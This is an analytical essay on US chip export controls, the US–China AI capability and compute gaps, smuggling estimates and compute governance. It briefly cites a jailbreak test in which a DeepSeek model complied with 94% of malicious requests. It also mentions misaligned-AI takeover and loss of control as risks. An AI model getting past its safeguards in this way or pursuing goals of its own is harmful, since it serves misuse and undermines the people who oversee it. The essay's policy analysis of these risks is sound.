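Even if superintelligence is close, a government should not necessarily race to build it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with payoffs that make racing look sensible whatever the other side does, then change two of them.

| One country's choice | If the rival does not race | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Do not race | 3 | 0 |
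| Race | 4, revised to 3 | 2, revised to 1 |

Export controls lower the value of a race between the United States and China because several kinds of catastrophe become more probable, including takeover by misaligned AI, deliberate misuse and preventive war. Safety research also suffers. Tests for dangerous behaviour are of little use if a country is in too much of a hurry to stop when a system fails them. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to do safety work with each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

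Racing alone is less valuable because AGI may not bring lasting dominance. The leader might need a large lead, and a rival could steal the model, sabotage data centres or threaten to attack them.

With the revised payoffs, a country gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back. But racing is still better if the rival races, 1 against 0, so any doubt about the rival's behaviour seems to favour it. Their case therefore depends heavily on another claim, that racing makes the rival more likely to race. Suppose the rival races with probability q if we race, and with probability p if we do not. The average payoffs are

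race: 3 − 2q

do not race: 3 − 3p

Holding back is better only if the rival's chance of racing when we hold back (p) is less than two-thirds of its chance when we race (q). If the rival is 90% likely to race when we do, holding back has to lower that to less than 60%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against taking the exact numbers seriously, and they expect the benefits of cooperation to make holding back more attractive. Even so, the calculation shows how much influence a country needs over its rival for holding back to be the better choice. A less hopeful game-theory report by the research organisation RAND suggests that incentives will continue to favour accelerating AGI development.

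Rendall and colleagues agree that the United States should avoid provoking a race. They warn that the United States could lose, that the contest could start a war, and that humans could lose control of AI altogether. They think China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence, since neither its public statements nor its behaviour suggests it, and neither country has the secrecy or technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. Two of the three authors also wrote the 2025 paper, so their agreement is not independent support for it.

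The evidence about secrecy and technology controls is also changing. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cited free movement of talent, modest government investment and the many freely downloadable frontier models as signs that there was no race. China's draft AI controls and the American remote-access rule are small steps away from that openness. If China also stopped its companies from publishing their best models, that would be much stronger evidence of a race than another complaint from its commerce ministry.

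### Controls as symptom and as cause

An export control can be a symptom of a race, a cause of one, or both. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, one country's racing might lead its rival to race because the rival may come to fear domination and may conclude that mutual restraint is impossible. An export control could have both effects even if the government imposed it only because it was concerned about missiles.

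The United States loosened its export controls in 2025, which offers a rough test of how much they were driving China's rush to build its own chips. If China had been rushing only because it couldn't buy American chips, the offer of the H200 should have reduced the effort. Instead, Beijing put conditions on imports to protect that effort. One explanation is that China would have pursued self-reliance anyway, in which case the controls had less effect than their critics think. Another is that the controls did cause the effort, and China no longer trusts an American promise to keep selling. Under either explanation, lifting a control does not undo the race, though a single episode can't show which is right.

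The model by Armstrong and colleagues can illustrate how an export control is both a symptom of enmity and a cause of changes in risk. Suppose an observer thinks the American lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.4, so that the risk is 50%. Washington then announces an export control, and the observer realises that enmity must already have been 0.5. This raises the observer's estimate of the risk to 60% before the control has had any effect. The control then widens the lead to 0.3 and raises enmity to 0.75. Because both have grown by half, the control's effects leave the risk at 60%.

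Suppose Washington withdraws the control a year later. The lead shrinks back to 0.2. If enmity also returned to 0.5, the risk would still be 60%. But if China has stopped trusting American suppliers and enmity stays at 0.75, safety falls to about 0.27 and the risk rises to 73%.

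## What export controls show about who reaches the frontier

If the US government keeps advanced chips from China, it partly decides which developers reach the frontier. That matters for catastrophe risk even if relations between the two governments don't change, because developers differ in how carefully they test their models and whether they let anyone download them.

Chinese developers have published little about safety. According to *2028* (2026), a policy paper by Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. The paper also cites a test by a US government centre in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests after a common jailbreak, a trick for getting past a model's safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. That result mainly concerns misuse, since a developer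 can train a model to refuse malicious requests without knowing whether the model has dangerous goals of its own. The lack of published evaluations is more worrying for loss of control, although a company can run tests without publishing the results.

Many Chinese developers also release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and strip of safeguards. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long such models take to match the earlier scores of closed models. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177. If a dangerous ability follows the same pattern, a closed developer's precautions might contain it for only about three months.

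In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a race also becomes more dangerous as the number of teams grows. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three frontier companies in the United States and dozens of strong developers in China. A chip shortage could reduce the number of Chinese developers, but it could also lead Beijing to pool the country's chips. In a scenario by the AI Futures Project, China gathers two-thirds of its AI compute into one national project, which leaves fewer Chinese competitors but makes one of them much stronger.

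### Measuring the capability gap

Epoch AI combines scores on many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its statistical model estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each AI model's capability together, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. GPT-5 scores 150 on the scale. A simple measure of a Chinese model's lag is how long before its release an American model first passed its score.

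Every model at the frontier of the index since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14, using scores through December 2025. It also found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been an average of 4 months behind closed ones, a gap of 8 points, or about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The two averages cover different models and different years, so they do not show that China caught up by 3 months.

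These figures are rough. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level with 153.5. But the confidence interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, from below GPT-5's score to above that of GPT-5.5, which came out three days after Kimi K2.6. Errors in different models' scores are probably correlated, so the gap is less uncertain than this interval suggests, but the lag for any single model could easily be wrong by months.

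Other measures differed sharply during 2026. Bloomberg Intelligence put the American performance lead at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). In August, *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from the consultancy Rhodium Group, rated the two sides level in AI models but the G7 and its partners dominant in chips. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3%.

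Harder tests, however, showed Moonshot's Kimi models well behind the top American ones. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in British and American government tests of cyberattack ability, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. At the end of October the firm Artificial Analysis revised its index, adding realistic software engineering, scientific work and more unpublished questions. Qi (祁, 2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, notes that Kimi K3.1 Pro had ranked fourth in the world on the old version. It came twelfth on the new one, with 47 points against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

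The percentage gap between two models shrinks automatically when a test becomes too easy. Models that score 97% and 94% look almost equal, but the second makes twice as many mistakes. The harder tests also involve long independent work, research and hacking, which are closer to what could make AI catastrophic. The 3% figure is therefore weak evidence that the two countries are level.

All of these comparisons also cover only models that outsiders can test. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners. When the strongest American models stay private, public rankings understate the American lead, unless Chinese companies are also holding back equally strong models.

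### The compute gap

The AI Futures Project estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15%. It also estimated that compute cost Chinese companies around 60% more than it would have without export controls. More recently, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* used customs records to estimate that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China made itself.

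Companies train models, though, and the compute gap between companies is wider than the gap between countries. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and that OpenAI outspent them by even more. The AI Futures Project estimated that Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute and DeepSeek barely 1%.

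Satellite images give a more direct view of one Chinese site. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is probably among the three largest AI data centres in China. They worked in steps:

- They counted and measured the cooling units on each building, because AI chips give off far more heat than ordinary servers. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI, with an estimated capacity of 286 megawatts.
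- Water vapour and the blur of moving fans suggested that three of the four were running.
- Huawei's sales record suggested which chips had gone into them. The estimate was about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each worth roughly three-quarters of an H100, and 8,000 older ones.

The total comes to about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times that total and about eight times the top of the interval. The estimate is weakest where it infers chips from cooling, because nobody outside Huawei has seen what is in the racks.

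China will not close this gap soon with its own chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% in 2028 without foreign memory. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of high-bandwidth memory that year, it would reach only about 11%.

DeepSeek is reportedly planning a cluster of at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). The projections in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* imply that each chip has about half the computing power of an H100. On that basis, the cluster would have roughly as much computing power as Horinger has today.

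### How a tenfold gap can shrink to seven months

If a Chinese developer has a tenth of the leader's training compute but equally good algorithms, its best model will match an older model that the leader trained with less compute and worse algorithms. The lag is the time since the leader trained that older model.

With OpenAI's compute growing 2.2-fold a year and algorithms improving about 3.5-fold, as Whitfill and colleagues estimate, the leader gains the equivalent of 7.7 times as much compute each year. Let G be the compute gap, and let h be how many times less compute the follower needs because it can learn from the leader's models. Then

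lag in years = log(G / h) / log(7.7)

| Compute gap | Lag with no help from the leader's models | Lag if that help cuts the compute needed threefold |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 9.5 months | 3.0 months |
| 10 times | 13.5 months | 7.1 months |
| 15 times | 15.9 months | 9.5 months |
| 20 times | 17.6 months | 11.2 months |
| 60 times | 24.1 months | 17.6 months |

A tenfold compute gap with threefold help gives a lag of almost exactly seven months, which is what Epoch AI measured, but the match is partly luck. The estimate of algorithmic progress is so uncertain that a tenfold gap with no help could mean a lag of 6 to 19 months. The formula also assumes that new methods reach China immediately. Still, it shows that a huge gap in compute is compatible with a small gap in capability.

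### What keeps Chinese developers close

Published methods are the most mundane explanation. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI points out that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several companies also built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. But a follower still has to work out the missing details and then train a new model, which might take three months, and the leader keeps improving in the meantime. Leaders can copy too. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that American developers now build products on Chinese open models.

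If shared methods explain most of why China is close to the American frontier, a tighter chip control should increase China's lag once, by as much as it widens the compute gap, and the lag should then hold steady. China would fall much further behind only if American companies published less or kept their secrets better.

Distillation means training one model on another model's outputs. A developer sends a stronger model a great many questions and teaches its own model to imitate the answers. When DeepSeek trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on outputs from its own R1 model, the results depended heavily on size:

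| Model | Competition mathematics (MATH) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32 billion parameters | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 7 billion parameters | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5 billion parameters | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The small models distilled from R1 kept most of its skill at mathematics but lost much of its skill at science. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed for a broad range of abilities severalfold, but not tenfold. Distillation doesn't take much data. About 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) were enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using fraudulent accounts to distil Claude.

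A chip control alone would leave most of this help in place. If American companies blocked distillation, the lag would grow by about six months, judging by the table of lags, if distillation really is worth a factor of three. Distilled models should also do worse on unfamiliar tests, because their developers may have fitted them to well-known benchmarks. Kimi's fall from fourth to twelfth fits that prediction, but it could also have happened because the new questions favor developers with more compute, so it is only modest evidence of distillation.

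Rented and smuggled chips make China's compute gap smaller than official trade figures suggest. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centres, and Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's compute. Chinese developers have long relied on Western hardware. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) found that over 90% of the 130 notable Chinese language models they examined from 2017 to 2024 were trained on it.

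Here a tighter control should hurt a developer directly. If a developer lost a third of its compute, a tenfold gap would become fifteenfold, which adds about 2.4 months to its lag under the formula. The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres is a chance to test this. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports from unnamed sources that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses its overseas chips entirely.

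That delay would matter even if each new Kimi model came as close to the frontier as the last one. A developer's newest model is on average half a release cycle old, so lengthening the cycle from six months to twelve makes it three months older. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that Chinese models could fall behind by up to nine months, and attributes this to the distillation crackdown as well as the controls. Moonshot may have its own reasons to sound pessimistic, such as wanting Beijing to approve more imports.

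Export controls would be least effective if Chinese researchers could get more out of each chip through their own ideas. China's lag should then stay about the same, or even shrink, after access tightens. DeepSeek has such ideas, including methods that reduce the memory a model needs and simplify its training. Epoch AI doubts that they add up to a lasting advantage, because developers need compute to test ideas and companies with more compute invented most of the big ones. It also notes that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs.

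GLM-5, which Zhipu built on Chinese chips, is a small test of whether developers can do without American ones. It came out in February 2026 and scores 146.6 on Epoch AI's index, a score OpenAI's o3 had passed ten months earlier. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out two weeks before GLM-5 and was less than six months behind. We can't tell from one pair of models whether chips or skill caused the difference, and Zhipu may have used distillation. Still, the result is consistent with the view that developers can do without American chips if they accept a delay of several months.

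### The gap without export controls

Nobody has observed the gap that would exist without export controls. If China trails by seven months, the controls might have added most of those months or almost none, and the measured gap would be the same.

If controls make compute 60% more expensive, as estimated, Chinese companies could buy 1.6 times as much on the same budget without them, and a tenfold compute gap would shrink to 6.25-fold. Assuming that help from American models reduces the effective gap threefold in both cases, removing controls would shorten the lag from about seven months to a little over four. On these assumptions, controls account for slightly under three months of the lag.

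That could be too low, because a shortage raises chip prices and also limits how many chips a company can get. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. It could also be too high. Epoch AI reports that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, so they would have trouble matching American spending even in a free market.

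Export controls could be having an effect even if the capability gap has held steady. Chinese developers may have become more skilled over the same years in which the controls began to take effect, and the two changes could cancel out. Epoch AI's weak guess is instead that neither the compute gap nor the capability gap has changed much. Tang Jie, then running Zhipu, said that the gap might be widening.

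tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, ask about another world that nobody has observed, in which American companies deliberately slow down to work on safety. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which comes from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and the use of American models in research. The second part would dry up to some extent if the American frontier stopped moving, because there would be nothing new to copy.

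So a seven-month lead might allow a pause of more than seven months. For example, if Chinese developers could improve only fourfold a year on their own, instead of 7.7-fold, they would need about ten months to catch up. If they already improve almost entirely on their own, the lead would allow a pause of only about seven months.

### DeepSeek

Chatham House and others treat DeepSeek's success as a sign that the controls failed. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and early reports put its training budget at about $6 million. If a Chinese company could approach the frontier for that price, keeping expensive chips from China would be nearly pointless.

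The AI Futures Project replies that later analysis put the cost closer to $1.6 billion, and that DeepSeek succeeded because it had bought a large number of chips just before the controls took effect. The smaller figure probably covers a single training run, and the larger one the hardware behind the whole company. The larger figure is more relevant, since a newcomer would need the hardware as well as the run. On this account, R1 was a poor test of the controls, because DeepSeek trained it largely on chips that the controls had not stopped. The AI Futures Project also argues that American models from about the same time gave better performance for their price.

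This is a good answer to the claim that R1 proved the controls useless. It also included a prediction that such successes would become harder to achieve, and the record since then is mixed. Chinese models kept up well through the first half of 2026, when Zhipu's GLM-5.2 topped one ranking for agentic coding, where a model carries out programming tasks by itself. But by December, no Chinese model was in the top ten of the revised Artificial Analysis index.

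How DeepSeek trains its newer models remains disputed. Anthropic's paper cites American officials and press reports that the company used banned American chips for its latest model as of May 2026. If so, that model is evidence of weak enforcement, but not much evidence about whether China could manage with the chips it can legally get. A model trained wholly on domestic hardware would be stronger evidence that it could. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators, one of several claims about Chinese hardware that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines. But parameter count is a poor measure of quality, and a model of that size could still be far from the frontier.

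### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's paper describes two ways the competition could look by 2028, when the company expects transformative AI to have arrived. In the first, the United States has closed the gaps in its controls on chips and chipmaking machines, blocked most distillation and promoted American AI abroad. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. In the second, the United States has left the gaps open or loosened the rules, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China then gains further ground by adopting AI faster and selling it cheaply.

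Anthropic has a commercial interest in the first scenario. It competes with cheap Chinese models, says Chinese companies copy its models, and would gain from a government campaign to sell American AI. This interest doesn't necessarily make its figures wrong, and the paper's estimate that Huawei will produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 is close to Epoch AI's.

The promised lead is harder to check. The paper cites a study projecting that stricter controls would leave the United States with roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Under the formula, if nobody could distil American models, an elevenfold gap would mean a lag of about 14 months, near the bottom of Anthropic's range. A 24-month lag would require a gap of about sixtyfold. Anthropic's best argument for the higher figure is that AI now helps build its successors, so a developer with more compute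 also finds better algorithms, and the two advantages compound.

The paper argues that a big lead would make AI safer by easing the pressure to cut corners and by making China more willing to discuss safety. The second claim is doubtful, because a government that is far behind may refuse any agreement that would keep it there. Much of the paper concerns repression and military power in the hands of the Chinese Communist Party. These are serious dangers, but most are separate from the risk of an AI catastrophe.

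Since May, events have moved somewhat towards the first scenario. The November rule restricts the rented data centres that the paper criticised, and Chinese models have fallen in at least one major ranking. However, the government still allows licensed sales of the H200, which fits the second scenario.

### If no one can align it

In the 2022 forum discussion, Sharmake argued that a developer's nationality is mostly irrelevant if nobody can align the system. If that is right, Anthropic's case for a lead matters less. The AI Futures Project partly agrees. Its researchers consider enforcing chip controls the most important step for anyone who wants the United States to win, but they worry most about misalignment and would be happiest if both countries stopped racing.

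How far the argument goes depends on how likely it is that alignment is out of reach. Let u be the probability that the first powerful AI causes a catastrophe whoever builds it. Otherwise, suppose that the risk is 10% with a careful developer and 30% with a careless one. The choice of developer then changes total risk by

(1 − u) × 20 percentage points

This is 16 points if u is 20% and 2 points if u is 90%. Someone very pessimistic about alignment should therefore care little about who wins, and barely change their estimate of catastrophe risk when an export control makes an American victory more likely.

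The calculation leaves out the possibility that a careful developer who can't align a system might decide not to build it yet. A lead over China makes it easier to wait, but only if the other American companies stop as well. On the revised Artificial Analysis index, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon are 3 points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, while the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro is 18 points behind. If Anthropic paused alone, an American rival would overtake it long before a Chinese one did.

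## What enforcement shows about whether computing power can be governed

A company that pauses alone loses its lead, so a lasting pause would require governments to hold every frontier developer to it. They could try to do this through compute governance, which means steering AI development by tracking, limiting or setting conditions on access to AI chips. If it works, governments can slow AI development when AI looks dangerous, which makes catastrophe less likely.

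Sastry and colleagues argued in 2024 that compute governance is feasible because compute has four properties:

- Detectability: Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, in a data centre that can cover several football fields and needs a great deal of power and cooling. In 2023 the world had only about 140 data centres of the size that developers used for GPT-4.
- Excludability: A developer has to own chips or rent them, and whoever holds the chips can refuse.
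- Quantifiability: Inspectors can count chips and measure their speed, memory and connections.
- Concentration: Very few companies design advanced chips, make them or build the machines that make them.

They rated two other inputs to AI, and the finished model, on the same properties.

| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
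| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

Compute does better mainly because nobody can copy it, so two developers can't use the same computing power at the same time. Anyone with an algorithm can copy it for almost nothing, which is why the US government failed when it tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. The ratings for trained models show why a limit has to take effect early. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so officials would struggle to find every copy of a dangerous model once it had spread.

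Sastry and colleagues also saw weaknesses. An owner could hide a data centre underground or inside a factory, and finding it would not reveal what it was running. The dominant chip companies could lose their position. Controls give their targets a reason to evade them or build a separate supply chain.

The American export controls are the first large trial of the theory.

### The comparison with uranium

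*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips the way they treat enriched uranium. Both are very hard to make, and how much of either someone has largely determines what they can do with it. Governments track shipments of uranium, measure the quantity before and after each journey, and warn their allies about suspicious activity. Under the proposal, chip sellers would have to name each recipient, and owners would report every resale or move. Inspectors would check that chips were where their owners had declared them to be and that discarded chips were out of use.

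Chips are harder to govern than uranium for several reasons. Companies buy them by the hundred thousand for ordinary business, so a suspicious order is less obvious. Developers can also use chips in another country over the internet. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb doesn't fall much over time, but Whitfill and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given AI capability falls about 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a limit designed to stop a project with 100,000 chips would have to stop one with about 2,300 chips three years later.

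Hendrycks and colleagues want these measures mainly to keep AI chips from terrorist groups and small pariah states, which the United States and China both have reason to do. They rely on deterrence between the two great powers, with each threatening to sabotage any project by the other that looks like a bid for dominance. The export controls use similar tools against a great power that doesn't accept them, so they are a harder test than the proposal was designed for.

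### How many chips got through

A year after the first export controls, the Washington think tank CNAS (2023) thought that smuggling was still fairly limited but would probably grow. Its 2025 report, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024. The range was wide, from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, because the estimate comes from simulations that extrapolate from known cases. In the median estimate, smuggled chips made up about 10% of the training compute that China acquired that year.

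Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) used two methods to estimate how much computing power was smuggled into China. One starts with chips that indictments and press reports describe as diverted or missing, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and scales that number up to account for undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of sellers in China by their typical sales. The medians are 530,000 and 700,000 respectively, and the combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. This is the basis for Epoch AI's estimate that about a third of China's compute was smuggled.

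The agreement between these estimates gives them only limited support. Epoch AI modelled sales in China largely as CNAS had, so the estimates are not fully independent. Its other method depends on a guess that investigators and journalists detect about 25% of diverted compute, with a range from 10% to 80%. That guess is based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on chip supply, gives a higher figure. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) reported that restricted Nvidia chips totaling over 1.5 gigawatts had ended up in China, excluding the weaker chips that Nvidia designed to comply with the rules. In December, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) published some of the evidence, from customs records. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it sent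 the server. A server made in Taiwan and shipped to China through Malaysia therefore appears in China's imports from Taiwan but not in Taiwan's exports to China. China's reported server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's reported server exports to China. Ordinary servers explain some of the gap, but those arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which suggests they are AI servers.

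We can compare SemiAnalysis's estimate of 1.5 gigawatts with the others by converting it into chips. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, says that the $2.5 billion of servers in one alleged smuggling case would need over 100 megawatts. Epoch AI counts about 80,000 chips in that case. At that rate, 1.5 gigawatts would power roughly 1.2 million chips, or somewhat fewer. Epoch AI's median estimate is 466,000 chips through 2025. SemiAnalysis found at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026, which would buy about 350,000 more at the same price per chip, for a total of about 820,000. The 1.5 gigawatt estimate therefore looks high, though SemiAnalysis's private data may cover routes that the customs records miss.

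Chips have proved countable only when somebody declares them. Inspectors can count declared chips, but Epoch AI's interval for undeclared ones is 1.3 million H100-equivalents wide, more compute than the world's largest AI data centre contains. If the United States and China agreed to limit compute, neither government could be sure at the start that China had declared all its chips.

### Megaspeed

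Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company with close ties to China. According to Grunewald, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. It put many of them in data centres in South-East Asia and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal. American officials suspect that it illegally sent others to China. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025, at the US government's request, it couldn't find about 50,000 of the chips. Nvidia later said it had located substantially all of them after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling.

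Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 after admitting to a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. The board reinstated him on 23 November, apparently at President Trump's request (Huamani and Madhani, 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*). Trump said the attorney general had confirmed there was no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). Congress is still investigating.

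Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long maintained that there was no evidence of chip smuggling, but on 3 December he told a Senate committee that he believed it was happening. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first acknowledgement that smugglers had taken Nvidia's advanced chips to China. Huang has good reason to deny smuggling, so his admission is good evidence that it is real, though it doesn't help us determine whether 300,000 chips were smuggled or a million.

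The most important detail is that officials were suspicious of Megaspeed as early as 2024, when the Commerce Department began investigating it, according to the government's timeline in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026). The department asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to the company the next month, when American and Singaporean officials also made on-site checks. Yet in November 2026 the Treasury secretary complained that Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China.

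Another case should have been even easier to notice, because the Bangkok firm that reportedly received the $2.5 billion of servers would have needed over 100 megawatts to run them, and Thailand's data centres have only a few hundred megawatts altogether. Large groups of chips do leave traces, as Sastry and colleagues expected, but officials were slow to act on the traces, partly because they had other priorities.

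### Too few inspectors

The Bureau of Industry and Security had a total budget of $191 million when CNAS examined it in 2025, and the White House had asked Congress for $313 million. Its enforcement budget had fallen in real terms while its duties grew. CNAS estimated that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases, while the bureau had $55 million a year to enforce export controls. Sebastian Mallaby, the host of the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, said offhand that about three American officials check goods bound for China, though the true number may be higher.

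Export controls have been enforced with so little money that their record is better evidence of what weak enforcement achieves than of what serious enforcement could. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* suggests that the government certify chip distributors, require approved shipping companies and replace paper documents with digital ones that officials can trace. None of this needs new technology. If the government adopted such measures and smuggling continued at the same rate, that would be much stronger evidence against compute governance than the record so far.

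### Users who never touch the chips

Export controls have been worst at stopping people in other countries from using chips remotely. For four years, the rules mostly covered where a chip went and who owned it. Chris McGuire, who worked on chip policy in the Biden White House, told Mallaby that DeepSeek could legally train its next model entirely on Microsoft's, Amazon's or Google's cloud. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute.

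The remote-access rule of November 2026 is meant to close this gap. Morrison Foerster and Stan set out its main terms:

- Suppliers anywhere in the world need a licence if they know that their chips will go into a data centre providing large amounts of compute to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. Subsidiaries of those companies count too, and so do data centres that take on such customers later.
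- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which officials consider unusually likely places for diversion. American companies are exempt if they file monthly reports.
- Systems that recommend products or posts to users of online shops and social media are exempt.
- Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or new licence requirements.

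Data centres that already serve Chinese customers on this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Chips already on their way when the rule took effect can still arrive until 21 December 2026. The public can comment until 19 January.

The rule affected business almost at once. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that, by SemiAnalysis's count, companies have delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business since the rule appeared. Nanos and colleagues add that banks have reportedly frozen loans for related projects and that some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips. The government has not had time to punish anyone, but most cloud companies and banks want to obey the law, so a clear prohibition can be enough to exclude many users.

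The controls still have some gaps. According to Nanos and colleagues, a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. Developers may also move training to chips inside China and rent foreign chips only to run their finished models.

In one respect, though, rented chips are easier to govern than chips in China, because their owner can cut off a customer in minutes but nobody can recall a smuggled chip. McGuire sees this as a possible advantage of letting Chinese companies use American clouds. Mallaby replied that officials can't cut off Chinese developers without knowing which accounts are theirs. The new rule should help, because it requires overseas data centres that serve companies in China and similar countries to identify their users.

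### Chips that report where they are

A chip could help to prove its own location. A computer at a known place sends it a question and times the answer. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the answer takes t milliseconds to come back,

distance to the chip ≤ 100 × t kilometres

An answer within one millisecond proves that the chip is no more than 100 kilometres away. Because no signal can travel faster than light, a chip can delay its answer to seem farther away but can't make itself seem nearer. A chip in Shanghai therefore couldn't pass as one in Kuala Lumpur unless someone had copied the secret key that identifies it.

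Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia plans to require location checks from cloud companies outside the United States but has given no start date. Nvidia's tracking tool covers about 100,000 chips, roughly 1% of the world's stock at most. Locations are accurate to about 20 miles at best, which might not be enough to tell Singapore from the nearest part of Malaysia but is easily enough to tell either from China. Bills in the Senate would have the Commerce Department track AI chips.

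Hendrycks and colleagues would go further and have chips disable themselves outside permitted areas. They think manufacturers could add this through updates to the chips' built-in software, without redesigning the hardware. Even location reporting alone would make diversion much easier to measure. If a thousand chips stopped reporting, officials would know which seller had supplied them and where to start looking. But a location check does nothing about remote access, since a chip in Malaysia rented to a Chinese developer would still report its location correctly.

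### A licence for models

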